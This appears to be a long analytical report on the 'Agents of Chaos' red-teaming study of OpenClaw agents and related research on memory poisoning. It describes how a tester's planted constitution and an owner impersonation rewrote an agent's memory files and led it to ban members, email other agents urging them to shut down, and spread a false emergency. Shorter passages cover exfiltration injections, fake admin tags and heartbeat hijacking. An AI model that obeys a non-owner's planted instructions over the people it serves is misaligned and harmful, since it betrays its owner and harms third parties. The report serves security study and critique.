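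The caption adds that Ash "committed" the changes, a term from version control software, which keeps earlier copies of files. Ash's memory evidently had such a history a few days earlier, so the old text was still recoverable if the tester left that history alone. Shapira and colleagues may therefore overstate the loss when they describe the attack as "effectively wiping" what the agent had accumulated.

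The tester also got Ash to change its name to "Amber" and reassign administrative access. According to the case study, the reassignment took the form of new instructions added to the text Ash worked from. Such instructions could change whom Ash treated as its administrator, but would not alone have given the tester control of the virtual machine. Chris could presumably still have stopped or reinstalled the agent.

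Shapira and colleagues call the result a "full compromise" of the agent's identity and governance, and the website calls it a "full system takeover." The website's phrase overstates the result if Chris kept control of the machine. Still, Ash had unrestricted shell access, so anyone it accepted as its administrator could have had it do a great deal on that machine.

### Three copies of MEMORY.md

The Agents of Chaos dashboard shows three versions of Ash's MEMORY.md, each from a time when Ash wrote out the whole file. The first is from February 4. The other two were written ten minutes apart on February 11, during the session in which the attack took place.

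A note on the dashboard warns against reading the three consecutive versions as before, during and after the attack. In the last version, the agent is still called "Amber" and the attacker still controls what the memory contains. Ash had therefore written the file at least twice during the attack, and the second write did not repair the damage from the first.

These copies are better evidence of what got into memory than anything published about the constitution, because the file and at least one false statement in it are known.

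The February 4 version is an imperfect baseline, however, because Ash kept editing its memory during the following week, including when Alex complained about the researchers' names. The differences between the first two versions would therefore include a week of other edits as well as the attacker's changes.

### How Ash got its name back

The agent became "Ash" again in a separate session, which the team labels as recovery after the attack. The case study doesn't mention a recovery. The published account leaves out who started the recovery, how long after the attack it happened, and whether anyone compared the repaired files with the old ones.

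The dashboard records no overwrite of MEMORY.md in the recovery session. The recovery may have corrected only IDENTITY.md, where OpenClaw keeps an agent's name. That could have brought "Ash" back while leaving the attacker's text in MEMORY.md. Alternatively, Ash or Chris may have restored the old memory file from version control. The dashboard tracks writes and edits in the agents' sessions, and it might not count a file restored through a shell command or by Chris working directly on the machine.

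The first possibility would be worse for an owner. Chris would have seen the right name and might have assumed the repair was complete, while OpenClaw kept loading the attacker's version of MEMORY.md into his private conversations with the agent.

The recovery did not stop Ash from accepting a false owner. On February 19, two days after the main experiment ended, Natalie Shapira impersonated Chris by the same method. She told Ash about an invented emergency, in which a named person was trying to harm Chris and all Jews, and asked it to spread the word as widely as possible. Ash emailed its whole contact list and tried to post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but its account was suspended. In its label for the session log, the team counted at least 52 agents contacted. Within minutes, people in the study were asking Shapira about the message.

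The team labeled her request as coming from #kimi25, the shared channel where Alex had confronted Ash two weeks earlier, rather than a new private one. If the label is right, the false name could also work in a channel Ash had used for weeks, although Ash may have been in a new session there.

### Did the false identity reach a later session?

Ash's suspicion of the tester did not carry over when the tester opened a new conversation. Shapira and colleagues emphasize this loss, warning of "session-boundary attacks" that reset an agent's defenses. The rewritten files add a second problem, because the new name and instructions in them would remain after the attack session ended.

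How far the false identity could spread depended on which files contained it. The rewritten MEMORY.md would have loaded only in private sessions, such as Ash's direct messages with Chris. If Ash also rewrote the files that load in every channel, as the published accounts indicate, the model would have received the attacker's text before every reply.

None of those accounts shows Ash acting on the rewritten files in a later session. Both February 11 copies come from the attack session, where the conversation alone could have kept the agent calling itself Amber. Shapira and colleagues do not describe Ash later turning Chris away or taking orders from the tester as its new administrator.

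The recovery session is the best hint that the false identity lasted. The agent's name changed back during that session, so it had presumably stayed "Amber" until then, and Ash may have begun the session under that name. But someone may also have opened the session by telling Ash that its files were wrong and asking it to fix them. In that case, the session would show that the files had kept the attacker's text, but not that Ash had obeyed it.

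The false emergency on February 19 doesn't fill this gap, because Shapira posed as Chris again and nothing in the account indicates that she relied on anything left in Ash's files.

If Chris had opened MEMORY.md in the meantime, an agent named Amber would have been much harder to miss than a link to server rules. The tester would have had to ask Ash for each further change to the files, but that would have been easy as long as Ash accepted the tester as its administrator.

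### Which attack came first?

The impersonation probably came before the constitution, but the published dates are inconclusive. The team's labels for the Discord logs give February 10 for the impersonation and February 11 for both constitution conversations. However, the dashboard gives February 11 for the rewriting of MEMORY.md.

A difference in time zones could explain the mismatch. Discord displays times in the reader's time zone, while software logs often use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). In a transcript from February 6, Aditya wrote at 12:04 a.m. that he had just sent an email, and Ash listed that email as sent at 6:03 a.m. UTC. With the same six-hour difference, anything after 6 p.m. on February 10 would be dated February 11 in UTC. If the labels use local time and the dashboard uses UTC, the two dates for the impersonation agree, and the impersonation came first.

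But the date on the Discord label may be only the day the conversation began. The tester could have returned to the channel on February 11 and had the files rewritten after Taglicht proposed the constitution.

The order of the two cases affects how to read them. If the impersonation came first and the recovery had not yet happened, Taglicht was dealing with an agent whose operating manual, including its safety rules, might have been the attacker's version. The agent's willingness to adopt a stranger's constitution would then be weaker evidence about ordinary OpenClaw agents. Nothing published indicates that this happened, and the team labels the agent Ash throughout, but Shapira and colleagues do not discuss the possibility.

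If the constitution came before the impersonation, rewriting all of the memory files would probably have removed Taglicht's link to it. Ash could then have kept using the constitution only if it found the link elsewhere, such as in a conversation that was still open, or if Taglicht sent it again. Restoring the files from just before the impersonation would have undone the rewrite but also brought back the link.

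## Why did the agent obey these instructions after refusing others?

On February 10, the day before Taglicht proposed the constitution, Sam tried several attacks on Ash, including asking it to post the fake system announcement. Ash refused every time. Shapira and colleagues present these attempts as Case Study 12. They don't name the agent in the paper, but they identify it as Ash on the project website.

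### What Ash refused

Sam wanted the announcement to appear on Moltbook. It contained encoded instructions for any agent reading it to email its identifier to an outside address and to post a false report that a server was about to lose its data. Ash called this attempted "data exfiltration" (sending private data out) and still refused after Sam claimed red-team privileges. Sam then uploaded an image of similar instructions pinned to a corkboard. Ash read them, recognized a variant of the earlier attack and refused again.

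Sam's other two methods were closer to jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to produce content its developer trained it to withhold. Sam typed fake commands that supposedly turned off Ash's safety filters, then asked how to hotwire a modern car. Sam also tried fake administrator tags and asked Ash to answer in the style of "Tom and Jerry." Ash replied that "fake authority tags don't grant authority."

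On the website, Shapira and colleagues say Ash rejected 14 distinct injection variants across all four methods. In the paper, the phrase "over 14 variations" comes at the end of the passage about tags and role-play, and may cover only those. If so, Ash was mostly refusing to give out restricted information, which is weak evidence about whether it would accept a stranger's rules for a chat server.

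| | Sam's tests | Taglicht's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Where the instructions were | Chat messages and an image | A linked document that Ash had helped write |
| Form | Requests, fake system text and role-play | Holidays and a table of bans |
| Most hostile request | Spread a data-stealing message to other agents | Manipulate other agents into shutting down |
| Attempts | More than 14 | Unknown, with rewording after refusals |
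| Result | Ash refused every time | Ash refused about half the holiday reminders, but eventually complied with every holiday |

The difference is too large to be luck. If Ash had a one in two chance of accepting each of Sam's requests, about the same as for a holiday reminder, it would have refused 14 in a row only about once in 16,000 tries. This calculation assumes the attempts were independent, but they were not, because Ash could probably see its earlier refusals in the same conversation. Even so, something about the constitution made Ash more willing to comply.

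### Visible harm

Unlike Sam's requests, most of Taglicht's did not look harmful. Other agents in the study also responded to how harmful a request looked. Mira and Doug carried out most of the file and shell tasks Natalie Shapira gave them, even those with no clear purpose, and refused mainly when something looked suspicious. Jarvis refused when a tester asked directly for a Social Security number contained in an email, but disclosed it when the tester asked for the whole email. On the website, Shapira and colleagues suggest that agents can resist an attack when the threat is "sufficiently legible."

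This explains the bans and the pirate jargon well, because removing members accused of violence is ordinary work for someone running a chat server, and talking like a pirate is harmless. It doesn't explain the emails to Flux, because an instruction to manipulate other agents into shutting down is openly hostile. The name "Agents' Security Test Day" may have made the emails look like an authorized exercise, although Ash had refused when Sam also claimed to be running an authorized test.

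Ash's response also changed when Taglicht reworded the constitution but kept the required behavior the same. Either the wording itself mattered, or the new versions made the same harm harder to notice. People outside the team would need to compare the rejected and accepted versions to tell which.

### Customs instead of orders

The holiday format may have made Taglicht's instructions look less like commands. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested five language models on 120 attack scenarios in OpenClaw, provides some experimental support for this. One test gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 three web pages that looked the same and were delivered the same way but were worded differently. The model checked the claim against other sources when the page used commands, but accepted it when the page used statements of fact.

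The table of banned members consisted of statements about who was banned and why, and the published account mentions no refusal to enforce it. However, the comparison by Wei and colleagues covered only three pages and used a different model from Ash's. Ash also refused about half the reminders to observe a holiday, though all the holidays were written as customs. Sam's role-play requests were also worded indirectly, and all of them failed.

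### A document Ash knew

Ash had helped write the constitution, so it may have treated the text as partly its own. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), which shares co-author Jasmine Cui with *Agents of Chaos*, tested a related effect. Agents had to summarize a web page containing a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. A command that merely pretended to come from the user succeeded 0–2% of the time on all but one model, where it succeeded 26% of the time. Adding text that imitated the model's own private reasoning raised the success rate to 56–70%.

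The fake reasoning worked because it imitated the target model's style. In a separate test, Ye and colleagues had another model rephrase it, keeping the argument but removing the target model's typical phrasing, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones.

A similar confusion could have led Ash to obey a constitution it had partly written. But the constitution was a set of server rules, not private reasoning, and Ye and colleagues did not test jointly written documents. It is also unknown how much of the text Ash wrote. Taglicht added the holidays himself, so the harmful passages might not have sounded like Ash.

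The link in Ash's memory may also have given the document extra authority. Wei and colleagues found that Kimi K2.5, Ash's model, carried out 77.5% of attacks planted in skill files (workspace files that tell an agent how to do particular tasks), compared with 60% of those in emails from trusted senders and 45% of those in web pages. The constitution was hosted on an outside site, like a web page, but Ash had saved it as a guide to its own conduct, like a skill file.

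Those figures don't isolate the effect of the source, because Wei and colleagues refined their attacks separately for each one. The order can also change with the software. When they ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Nanobot, another agent framework, email attacks succeeded more often than attacks in skill files.

OpenClaw also handles the two kinds of text differently. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* reports that OpenClaw loads skills written by outsiders without distinguishing them from the owner's instructions. By contrast, *LivePI* (2026), a set of prompt injection tests, reports that OpenClaw labels the contents of an opened file as a tool result. If Ash opened the constitution with a tool, the text probably arrived with a similar label. The model could then have treated the text as information, but nothing prevented it from following the text as an order.

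Ash refused one version of a holiday and accepted the next after the wording changed. Ash's part in writing the constitution and the saved link were the same both times, so they cannot explain the different responses. They could still explain why Ash was more receptive to the constitution than to Sam's messages.

### Repeated attempts

Retrying helps explain why Ash ended up observing every holiday, but it can't explain the contrast with Case Study 12, since Sam also tried many times.

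The changes each tester made between attempts may matter more. Sam mostly changed the format of the instructions, from code to an image to fake tags, while Taglicht rewrote the instructions themselves, sometimes guided by Ash's refusals.

Sam's tricks were also more familiar. According to Ye and colleagues, a model can resist prompt injection either by recognizing that the text comes from a source with no authority, which would also protect it against new attacks, or by recognizing a type of attack from its training. Unlike a holiday in a chat server's constitution, an order to ignore all other commands is a well-known type of attack. Ash's record is what one would expect from a model that relied on recognizing familiar attacks.

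Shapira and colleagues interpret Case Study 12 differently, suggesting that Ash responded to the meaning of Sam's requests rather than their format. Ash's refusal to forge an email sender's address partly supports this, because that request came in plain language and Ash kept refusing through several rewordings. But forged email is also a familiar kind of attack. A better test would be to put a harmless request inside fake administrator tags. An agent that judges meaning should carry it out, while one that reacts to format should refuse.

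### What would separate the explanations?

Visible harm and wording are the best-supported explanations, because both fit how agents behaved elsewhere in the study or in later experiments. The study can't show how much each contributed, or whether co-authorship and the saved link had any effect, because all four changed at once between Sam's tests and Taglicht's.

Other things may have changed too. Sam worked in a channel called #red-teaming, and the name may have alerted Ash to an attack. The paper dates the OpenClaw upgrade to February 10, the day of Sam's tests, but the website's timeline puts it on February 8, so it is unclear whether Ash ran the same software in both cases. The impersonation attack that rewrote Ash's files may also have happened between the two cases.

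An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the requested action the same, such as removing a particular member from a server. It would vary whether the agent had helped write the document, whether the request was presented as a custom or an order, whether it arrived through a saved link or in chat, and whether the stated reason was innocent or openly hostile. Testing all 16 combinations with 20 fresh agents each would take 320 runs. Each feature would be present in half of them, which should be enough to detect a difference of 15 to 20 percentage points in how often agents comply. To measure the effect of retrying, researchers could record each agent's first response separately from its responses to reworded requests.

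### Is prompt injection a fixable bug?

Shapira and colleagues argue that better engineering alone may not solve the problem. They call a failure "contingent" if engineers could probably fix it within the current design and "fundamental" if it may require a different design, though they acknowledge that the boundary is not always clear. For example, the lack of a private workspace is contingent because developers could add one, but an agent's failure to understand that other people can see its workspace may be fundamental.

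The red-teaming team concludes that instructions and data are "fundamentally indistinguishable" to a language model, and that prompt injection is "a structural feature, not a fixable bug." The model receives everything as text in one context window. Labels can show where each piece of text came from, but the model still has to work out which text to obey, and an attacker can write text that misleads it.

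Shapira and colleagues also argue that agents lack a "stakeholder model," a consistent picture of whom they serve, who else their actions affect and what they owe each person. OpenClaw can tell an agent who its owner is, but the model cannot itself check that a message comes from that person. In practice, they write, agents tend to satisfy whoever is speaking most urgently, recently or coercively. Ash gave weight to a set of rules without establishing whether their author had authority over it, so Taglicht did not need to be coercive.

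Ye and colleagues provide evidence for part of this argument. They trained a simple classifier to detect a text's source label from a model's internal activity. In a conversation about gardening, the model's reasoning passages scored 85% as its own reasoning. The score didn't change when the researchers labeled the whole conversation as coming from the user, so for this model, style outweighed the label. Across 1,000 attempts to steal data from agents, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier showed the least confusion about the source and 70% when it showed the most.

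The evidence shows that models separate instructions from data unreliably, but "indistinguishable" is too strong. Ash told Sam's fake commands apart from real ones, and most of the models that Ye and colleagues tested almost always ignored the plain injection.

Some of the weakness also lies outside the model. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) calls the exposure structural too, but attributes it to an agent that keeps taking in material from sources of mixed trustworthiness while able to act with little interruption. Developers can change that without a new kind of language model. Shapira and colleagues list owner impersonation as an example of the fundamental problem, but storing the owner's Discord ID, as they suggest, would partly fix it.

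### How far can training help?

The best reply to the structural argument is that training can make successful attacks much rarer, even if every model still reads instructions and data as one stream of text. Developers train models to give some sources more weight than others and to refuse harmful requests. Across the six models that Ye and colleagues tested, standard jailbreaks and plain harmful requests succeeded only 0–4% of the time. They took the jailbreak rates from OpenAI's model cards, the reports it publishes about its models.

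Models also differ widely in how well they resist attacks. In the OpenClaw tests by Wei and colleagues, attacks succeeded 40% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 61% against Kimi K2.5 and 75% against GPT-5.1. Sonnet never forwarded credentials or took a destructive action, while GPT-5.1 did each in at least 60% of the relevant tests. All the models ran on the same software and had to handle instructions mixed with other text, so the differences must come from the models, and training is the most likely cause. A model more like Sonnet might have refused more often than Ash did to email Flux.

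Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Tag* describes an Anthropic agent that many people share in the workplace chat service Slack, a setting closer to Ash's. The firm tried to inject instructions through Slack messages, GitHub issues and project documents, and the agent refused all of them. This is encouraging, but one team's failure to break an agent is limited evidence, because several researchers failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded.

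Resistance to one kind of attack may not carry over to another. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) reports that text instructions planted in skill files worked only 3.3% of the time on Claude Opus. When the researchers put the harmful behavior in a program that came with the skill, it worked at least 77% of the time on every model they tested, because the agents generally ran the program without inspecting it. Similarly, Ye and colleagues found that fake reasoning raised the success rate of jailbreaks against OpenAI's GPT-5 models to between 17% and 52%.

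Supporters of training have therefore shown that it can greatly reduce the success rate of known attacks, but not that it can make a model withstand someone who keeps adapting, as Taglicht did. If training had raised Ash's refusal rate from 50% to 95%, an attacker with 14 independent attempts would still have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. At a refusal rate of 99%, the chance would be about 13%. These chances would be higher if the attacker learned from each refusal, and probably lower if the agent reported the first attempt to its owner.

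## How much does one case like this show?

A single successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and Shapira and colleagues designed their study around that fact. They argue that researchers need extensive evidence to show that an agent is robust, but "only a single concrete counterexample" to show that it is vulnerable. They compare their approach to penetration testing, in which an organization has people try to break into its systems before criminals do.

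The constitution case meets this standard because it proves that such an attack can work on an OpenClaw agent, though it doesn't show how often the attack would work.

### Why the study gives no failure rate

Shapira and colleagues write that they did not document all of their unsuccessful attempts, so readers cannot estimate a success rate from their results. They also call their experiments simple and "not robust."

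Testers could also change their goal partway through. Case Study 1 began as a test of whether Ash would keep a fictional password secret from its owner. Ash revealed that a secret existed but not what it was. When Ash later reset its email setup to get rid of the message containing the password, the team counted that as a successful demonstration. Following up on surprises is a good way to discover problems, but it produces more successes than a test with a fixed goal would.

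Even a perfectly documented success would be weak evidence of how often the attack works. If the team had picked one OpenClaw agent at random, tried the constitution on it and succeeded, the usual 95% confidence interval for the success rate across all such agents would run from 2.5% to 100%. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which measures how consistently agents perform, recommends running identical tasks many times and systematically varying the user's input. Taglicht did vary his wording, but without published counts nobody can calculate a success rate from his attempts.

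The finding about memory has several more specific limits:

- **One agent.** Taglicht tried the constitution only on Ash, as far as the published account shows. Ash was also the agent that testers attacked most often. By February 11 they had spent nine days persuading and accusing it, so its files and conversations were unlike those of a new agent.
- **One model.** Ash ran on Kimi K2.5. The team reports no similar test on Doug or Mira, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6.
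- **One attacker.** Nobody else is reported to have tried the method, so its success may have depended on Taglicht's skill.
- **Rewording.** Ash refused some versions of the instructions, and Taglicht had to revise them.
- **A human reminder.** The case does not show a planted instruction taking effect without one.

The last two limits mean the attack took more work than many summaries suggest. But Taglicht had only a few days before the main experiment ended, and a criminal with more time or several helpers might do better. Other agents could therefore be more or less vulnerable than this case suggests.

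### Why refusing half the time offers little protection

An agent that refuses half of all harmful instructions may offer little protection against an attacker who can retry, because the attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose each try has a 50% chance of success and the tries are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is 75% with two tries and about 97% with five.

If each of *n* independent tries succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table shows this chance for three refusal rates.

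| Refusal rate per try | 1 try | 2 tries | 5 tries | 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% |
| 99% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are only illustrative, because Taglicht's attempts were not independent. Learning from refusals would have raised his chances, while any suspicion he aroused in Ash would have lowered them.

Ash eventually gave in on every instruction Taglicht tried, so it was not always refusing half of them and always obeying the other half. An agent that behaved that way would also refuse "half the time," but retrying would be useless against it.

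The 50% figure is rough. If it came from only six tries, three of them refusals, a 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate would run from about 12% to 88%. Even at 88%, at least one of five independent tries would succeed about 47% of the time, so the conclusion that retries weaken this kind of protection does not depend on the exact rate.

### The objection that the setup was unsafe

According to de Boer, in *AI Agents Crumble Under Guilt Trips, Northeastern Study Reveals*, OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, argues that the researchers went against OpenClaw's recommendations by giving the agents root access, or full administrator control of a machine. *Science* also quoted Steinberger in its March 23, 2026 feature on the study.

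*The Premise*, an unsigned web page that defends OpenClaw, attributes three complaints to Steinberger and another core team member, named only as Vignesh. First, OpenClaw is a personal assistant for one user, and the researchers put it in a hostile group chat. Second, they tested no comparable product, such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Third, they connected the agents to Moltbook, which the page calls a known insecure configuration. The page also quotes Vignesh as calling it "pretty disingenuous" to set up software in ways it isn't meant for and then claim to have red-teamed it.

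According to de Boer, the researchers reply that real users often bypass permission prompts to avoid constant interruptions. Wired's *OpenClaw Agents Can Be Guilt-Tripped Into Self-Sabotage* adds that OpenClaw's guidelines call communication with multiple people inherently insecure, but that nothing technical prevents it. Shapira and colleagues also say they invited adversarial testing to match situations that publicly deployed agents will inevitably face.

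The charge of disingenuousness is unfair to the revised paper, which states that the setup did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations. But the abstract still describes "realistic deployment settings," which is too strong for a system the paper itself calls homebrewed.

The complaint about root access has little bearing on the constitution case, because an agent without administrator rights could also have saved the link, removed people from Discord and emailed Flux. Root access matters more in the impersonation case, where the impersonator asked Ash to shut down the system.

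The complaint about multiple users is much stronger. Taglicht's proposal and the later reminder both reached Ash through chat. If Ash had accepted messages only from Chris, Taglicht would have needed another way to reach it, such as an email or a web page that Ash was going to read. He would also have had to get Ash to save the link and return to it later without chatting with Ash. The study did not test whether he could have done that.

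The case therefore shows a weakness in agents that take messages from outsiders, but only suggests one in private assistants. The first group is still important because companies now offer agents for whole teams to share. The reply about permission prompts supports giving an agent broad access to a computer, but not the researchers' decision to let twenty people try to manipulate it.

The team did not compare OpenClaw with its competitors, so the study cannot show that OpenClaw is less safe than they are. The team also ran no agent with the recommended settings, which leaves unknown how much those settings would have helped. The conclusion that this agent was vulnerable in this configuration still holds.

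Moltbook plays no part in the published account of the constitution attack. Shapira and colleagues write that 2.6 million agents registered there in its first weeks, so connecting an agent to it was not unusual.

### Inconsistencies in the public record

The team's publications differ from one another on several details. Most of the differences are minor, but they have caused some of the confusion in other accounts.

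| Detail | Published versions | Likely explanation or consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the study | February 2–17, or "14 days," on the website; February 2–22 on the revised paper's timeline; 22 days on the memory dashboard | The longer periods probably include later logs and the case from February 19 |
| OpenClaw upgrade | February 10 in the paper; February 8 on the website | Both dates come before the constitution |
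| Number of cases | Eleven "representative case studies" in the abstract; ten in the methods section; ten vulnerabilities on the website | The eleven include a case of two agents cooperating usefully |
| Message relay between Ash and Flux | At least nine days in the first version; about one hour in the revised version | The revised version links to the logs |
| Email reset in Case Study 1 | Ash "destroyed its entire mail server" on the website; it disabled its local email client in the paper | Ash wiped its own setup, but the mailbox survived at the email provider |
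| Cases involving Ash | Eight in the website's list of agents; at least nine according to the website's case descriptions | The list omits Case Study 2, in which Ash gave a non-owner 124 email records |

The relay shows how large a correction can be. In the first version, it ran for over a week until the owner intervened, but in the revised version the agents stopped it themselves after a roughly 200 times shorter run.

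The relay used cron jobs on February 8. Cron jobs often failed before the upgrade, so the earlier upgrade date is plausible. If that date is right, Ash was probably running the same version during Sam's failed attacks and the constitution attack.

Shapira and colleagues leave Flux and Jarvis out of the constitution case on the website, but because the list of agents is incomplete, this is very weak evidence that nothing further happened to them.

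More details could still change. The *Suggestions* page for Agents of Chaos, where the team collects proposed corrections, has a label for those that still need an author's confirmation. Anyone citing a number from the study should therefore say which version it comes from.

### What press accounts got wrong

This case shows that one OpenClaw agent, running on Kimi K2.5 in a shared chat server, followed a non-owner's planted instructions after reminders and some rewording. Several articles generalized from this agent to agents as a whole. The Daily Perspective's *AI agents crumble under pressure* (2026), an AI-generated article, describes the constitution attack as a way to "permanently manipulate" an agent and calls the exposure a design flaw in "agentic systems broadly." The study doesn't show that the flaw is that widespread or that the manipulation is permanent. The main experiment ended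 six days after Taglicht proposed the constitution, and Chris could have deleted the link at any time.

Shapira and colleagues argue that the risk extends to other systems that take instructions from files. They support this with research by Schmotz and colleagues on prompt injection through skill files, so the wider claim doesn't rest on Ash's case alone.

Taglicht planted the instructions deliberately, and the team had encouraged testers to break the agents. The Daily Perspective nevertheless says malicious attacks did not cause the failures, which "emerged under ordinary use." The researchers also never tried to sample typical agents or typical use, though the article suggests the findings are representative.

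Other articles also generalized from single cases. TechRepublic reported that "agents" handed over Social Security numbers and bank details when asked to forward an email, but the case involved only Jarvis. De Boer wrote that OpenClaw agents sabotage themselves when people make them feel guilty, and gave the shutdown of an email app as an example. The guilt experiment involved only Ash, and the email reset was a different case. Shapira asked for that reset and approved it twice when Ash checked with her before carrying it out. Wired also left out these approvals when it described her amazement at the result.

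The summary that agents "went rogue" was also misleading. The blog post *Autonomous language-model-powered agents went rogue* (2026) quotes ScienceAdviser, the newsletter of *Science*, as reporting that agents went rogue in 11 case studies. One of these was the useful cooperation between Doug and Mira. In another, the model provider's service kept cutting off Quinn's answers on politically sensitive topics, which is a problem for users but not an agent going rogue.

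Some errors came from the researchers' side. NDTV reported that agents got stuck in "nine-day loops," which matches the first version of the paper but not the revised one. Northeastern University announced that agents could be manipulated into "erasing entire email servers," and the project website still describes the reset of Ash's local email setup in similar terms.

Reporters also made mistakes about the paper and its authors. Pemberton, writing in *The New World*, called it peer-reviewed, but it was a preprint. Futurism's *That Escalated Quickly* got this right but described David Bau, the head of the lab, as a PhD student.

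In *AI agents aren't going rogue, they're just bad at following instructions*, Boran (2026) criticized the alarm over the study and called for more attention to guardrails. That is a reasonable response to the talk of rogue agents, but the title's explanation doesn't fit the constitution case. Ash followed its instructions and removed the study's first author from the server, even though the instructions came from someone with no authority to give them.

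## What have other tests of memory poisoning found?

Security researchers had planted text in the memories of AI systems well before Taglicht approached Ash, and several teams have since measured how often such attacks work. Most reported success rates for OpenClaw agents fall between 40% and 90%. The teams define success differently, though, so a higher rate in one test does not necessarily mean a weaker agent.

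### Memory attacks before OpenClaw

Tests of memory poisoning go back at least to *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), in which Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues built a chat app on GPT-4 with a simple data store to simulate long-term memory. A prompt injection got the model to save part of the attack in that store. The researchers then reset the app, and it behaved normally until a user asked a question that required reading the store. The model then retrieved the saved text and followed it again. Because the team had built the app for the experiment, the test showed that the attack was possible, but not that any product on the market was vulnerable.

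OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory feature in 2024, and the security researcher Johann Rehberger tried to write to that memory from a linked Google document, an uploaded image and a web page. His blog post *ChatGPT*, on Embrace The Red, shows that the document and the image could both add false memories, which persisted into new chats. The web page failed at first and worked only a few times after he changed his approach. ChatGPT displayed a "Memory updated" notice when it saved something, so an attentive user could have caught the change. OpenAI closed his report as a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability.

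Rehberger published a more serious version that September. In Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a malicious website plants an instruction that makes ChatGPT's Mac app send everything the user types, and every reply, to an outside server in all later chats. OpenAI blocked the route the data took out of the app, but untrusted pages and documents could still write to memory. Rehberger also pointed out that an attacker could use the connection to the server to update the planted instructions. Taglicht could later do the same through his editable document.

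ChatGPT used a separate model to read web pages, and that model could not access the user's memories. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT "Command Memories" Injection via SearchGPT* reports that researchers at the security company got around this by having the reading model pass instructions to ChatGPT. A comment under a popular article could have changed the memories ChatGPT kept for someone who asked it to summarize the article. Google's Gemini had a similar weakness. OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025) reports that Rehberger and others planted false data in its long-term memory.

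All of these attacks relied on material that the victim's assistant would read. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that when many people share one agent, an ordinary user can poison its memory just by asking it questions. Their test agents save past requests together with the reasoning that followed. For each new request, the agent retrieves the three to five most similar records and uses them as examples. An attacker can ask questions that lead the agent to save faulty reasoning about, for example, a particular patient. When someone else later asks about that patient, the agent may retrieve the faulty records and return another patient's data.

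The researchers tried this in six combinations of agent, model and dataset, covering hospital records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions. The agents wrote the faulty reasoning in response to 98.2% of the attacker's requests, and repeated it in 76.8% of their replies to later requests about the same patient, drug, product or term.

Those agents started with empty or nearly empty memories, which probably helped the attacker. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless requests from 25 to 100, the attack's later success rate fell from 69% to 31% on one set of hospital records, but changed much less on another set and in the shopping test. A long history may therefore make an agent harder to poison in this way, but not reliably.

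### Three reports from February 2026

On February 3, 2026, eight days before Taglicht proposed the constitution, McCauley, Schulz and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer described an attack on an OpenClaw agent in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*. They had a user ask the agent to summarize a web page containing text that imitated the agent's own reasoning. The text got the agent to run a program that added instructions to HEARTBEAT.md, the checklist for OpenClaw's scheduled check-ins. From then on, the agent visited the researchers' server every 30 minutes, looked for new tasks and carried them out.

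Like the constitution, this attack relied on a saved link to text that an outsider could change. It did not need the reminders that Taglicht sent, because the heartbeat prompted the agent instead. Attacks that use saved links therefore do not always need reminders, although Taglicht's did.

The instructions reached the memory file differently, however. Ash saved a link after a conversation about server rules, while HiddenLayer's agent ran a program that edited the file. In a second demonstration, McCauley and colleagues used an injection to change the agent's memories so that it wrote in capital letters in every session. They give no success rate for either attack.

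MITRE (2026), a nonprofit that catalogs attacks on AI systems, included the first demonstration in its February 9 review of OpenClaw. MITRE also noted that OpenClaw stored web text, the user's commands and the output of third-party skills in the same way, without trust levels or expiry dates. It classed memory poisoning in OpenClaw as "demonstrated" rather than "realized," its label for techniques that real attackers already use.

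Companies were already trying something similar on other assistants. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026), published the next day, describes "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the user's assistant with a request already filled in. Along with the request for a summary is an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All 31 were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Some had used free tools that their makers advertise as a way to get a website into an AI's memory.

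The assistant receives such a request as if the user had typed it, so it has even less reason for suspicion than Ash had. But Microsoft does not say how many of the 50 requests succeeded in changing an assistant's memory. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behavior that people had reported in Microsoft's own Copilot. The report's story about a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions on a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. The report does establish that people outside research labs have a motive for memory poisoning and have started trying it.

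### What a poisoned agent does

None of these reports measured what an OpenClaw agent does once its files contain an attacker's text. *Your Agent, Their Asset*, from April 2026, did. Its researchers divide what an agent keeps between sessions into three parts:

- **Capability** is what the agent can do. It consists of skills, which can include both written instructions and programs.
- **Identity** is how the agent should behave and whom it serves. It covers SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, USER.md and AGENTS.md.
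- **Knowledge** is what the agent has learned, including facts, habits and the owner's preferences. It is stored in MEMORY.md.

The team ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and local files. Stripe was in test mode, so no money moved. The twelve scenarios included emailing a passport scan to a stranger, canceling subscriptions and deleting the agent's own workspace.

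In each test, the researchers first got the harmful text or program into the agent's persistent state. Then, usually in a new session, they sent a request that would lead a poisoned agent to do harm. In one scenario, they had the agent record an invented habit of issuing refunds in batches. When a later message asked for the usual refunds, the agent issued them without checking. An agent with a clean memory treated the same request as a serious financial step and asked for confirmation.

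The table shows how often each model carried out the harmful act. Each figure is an average over five runs.

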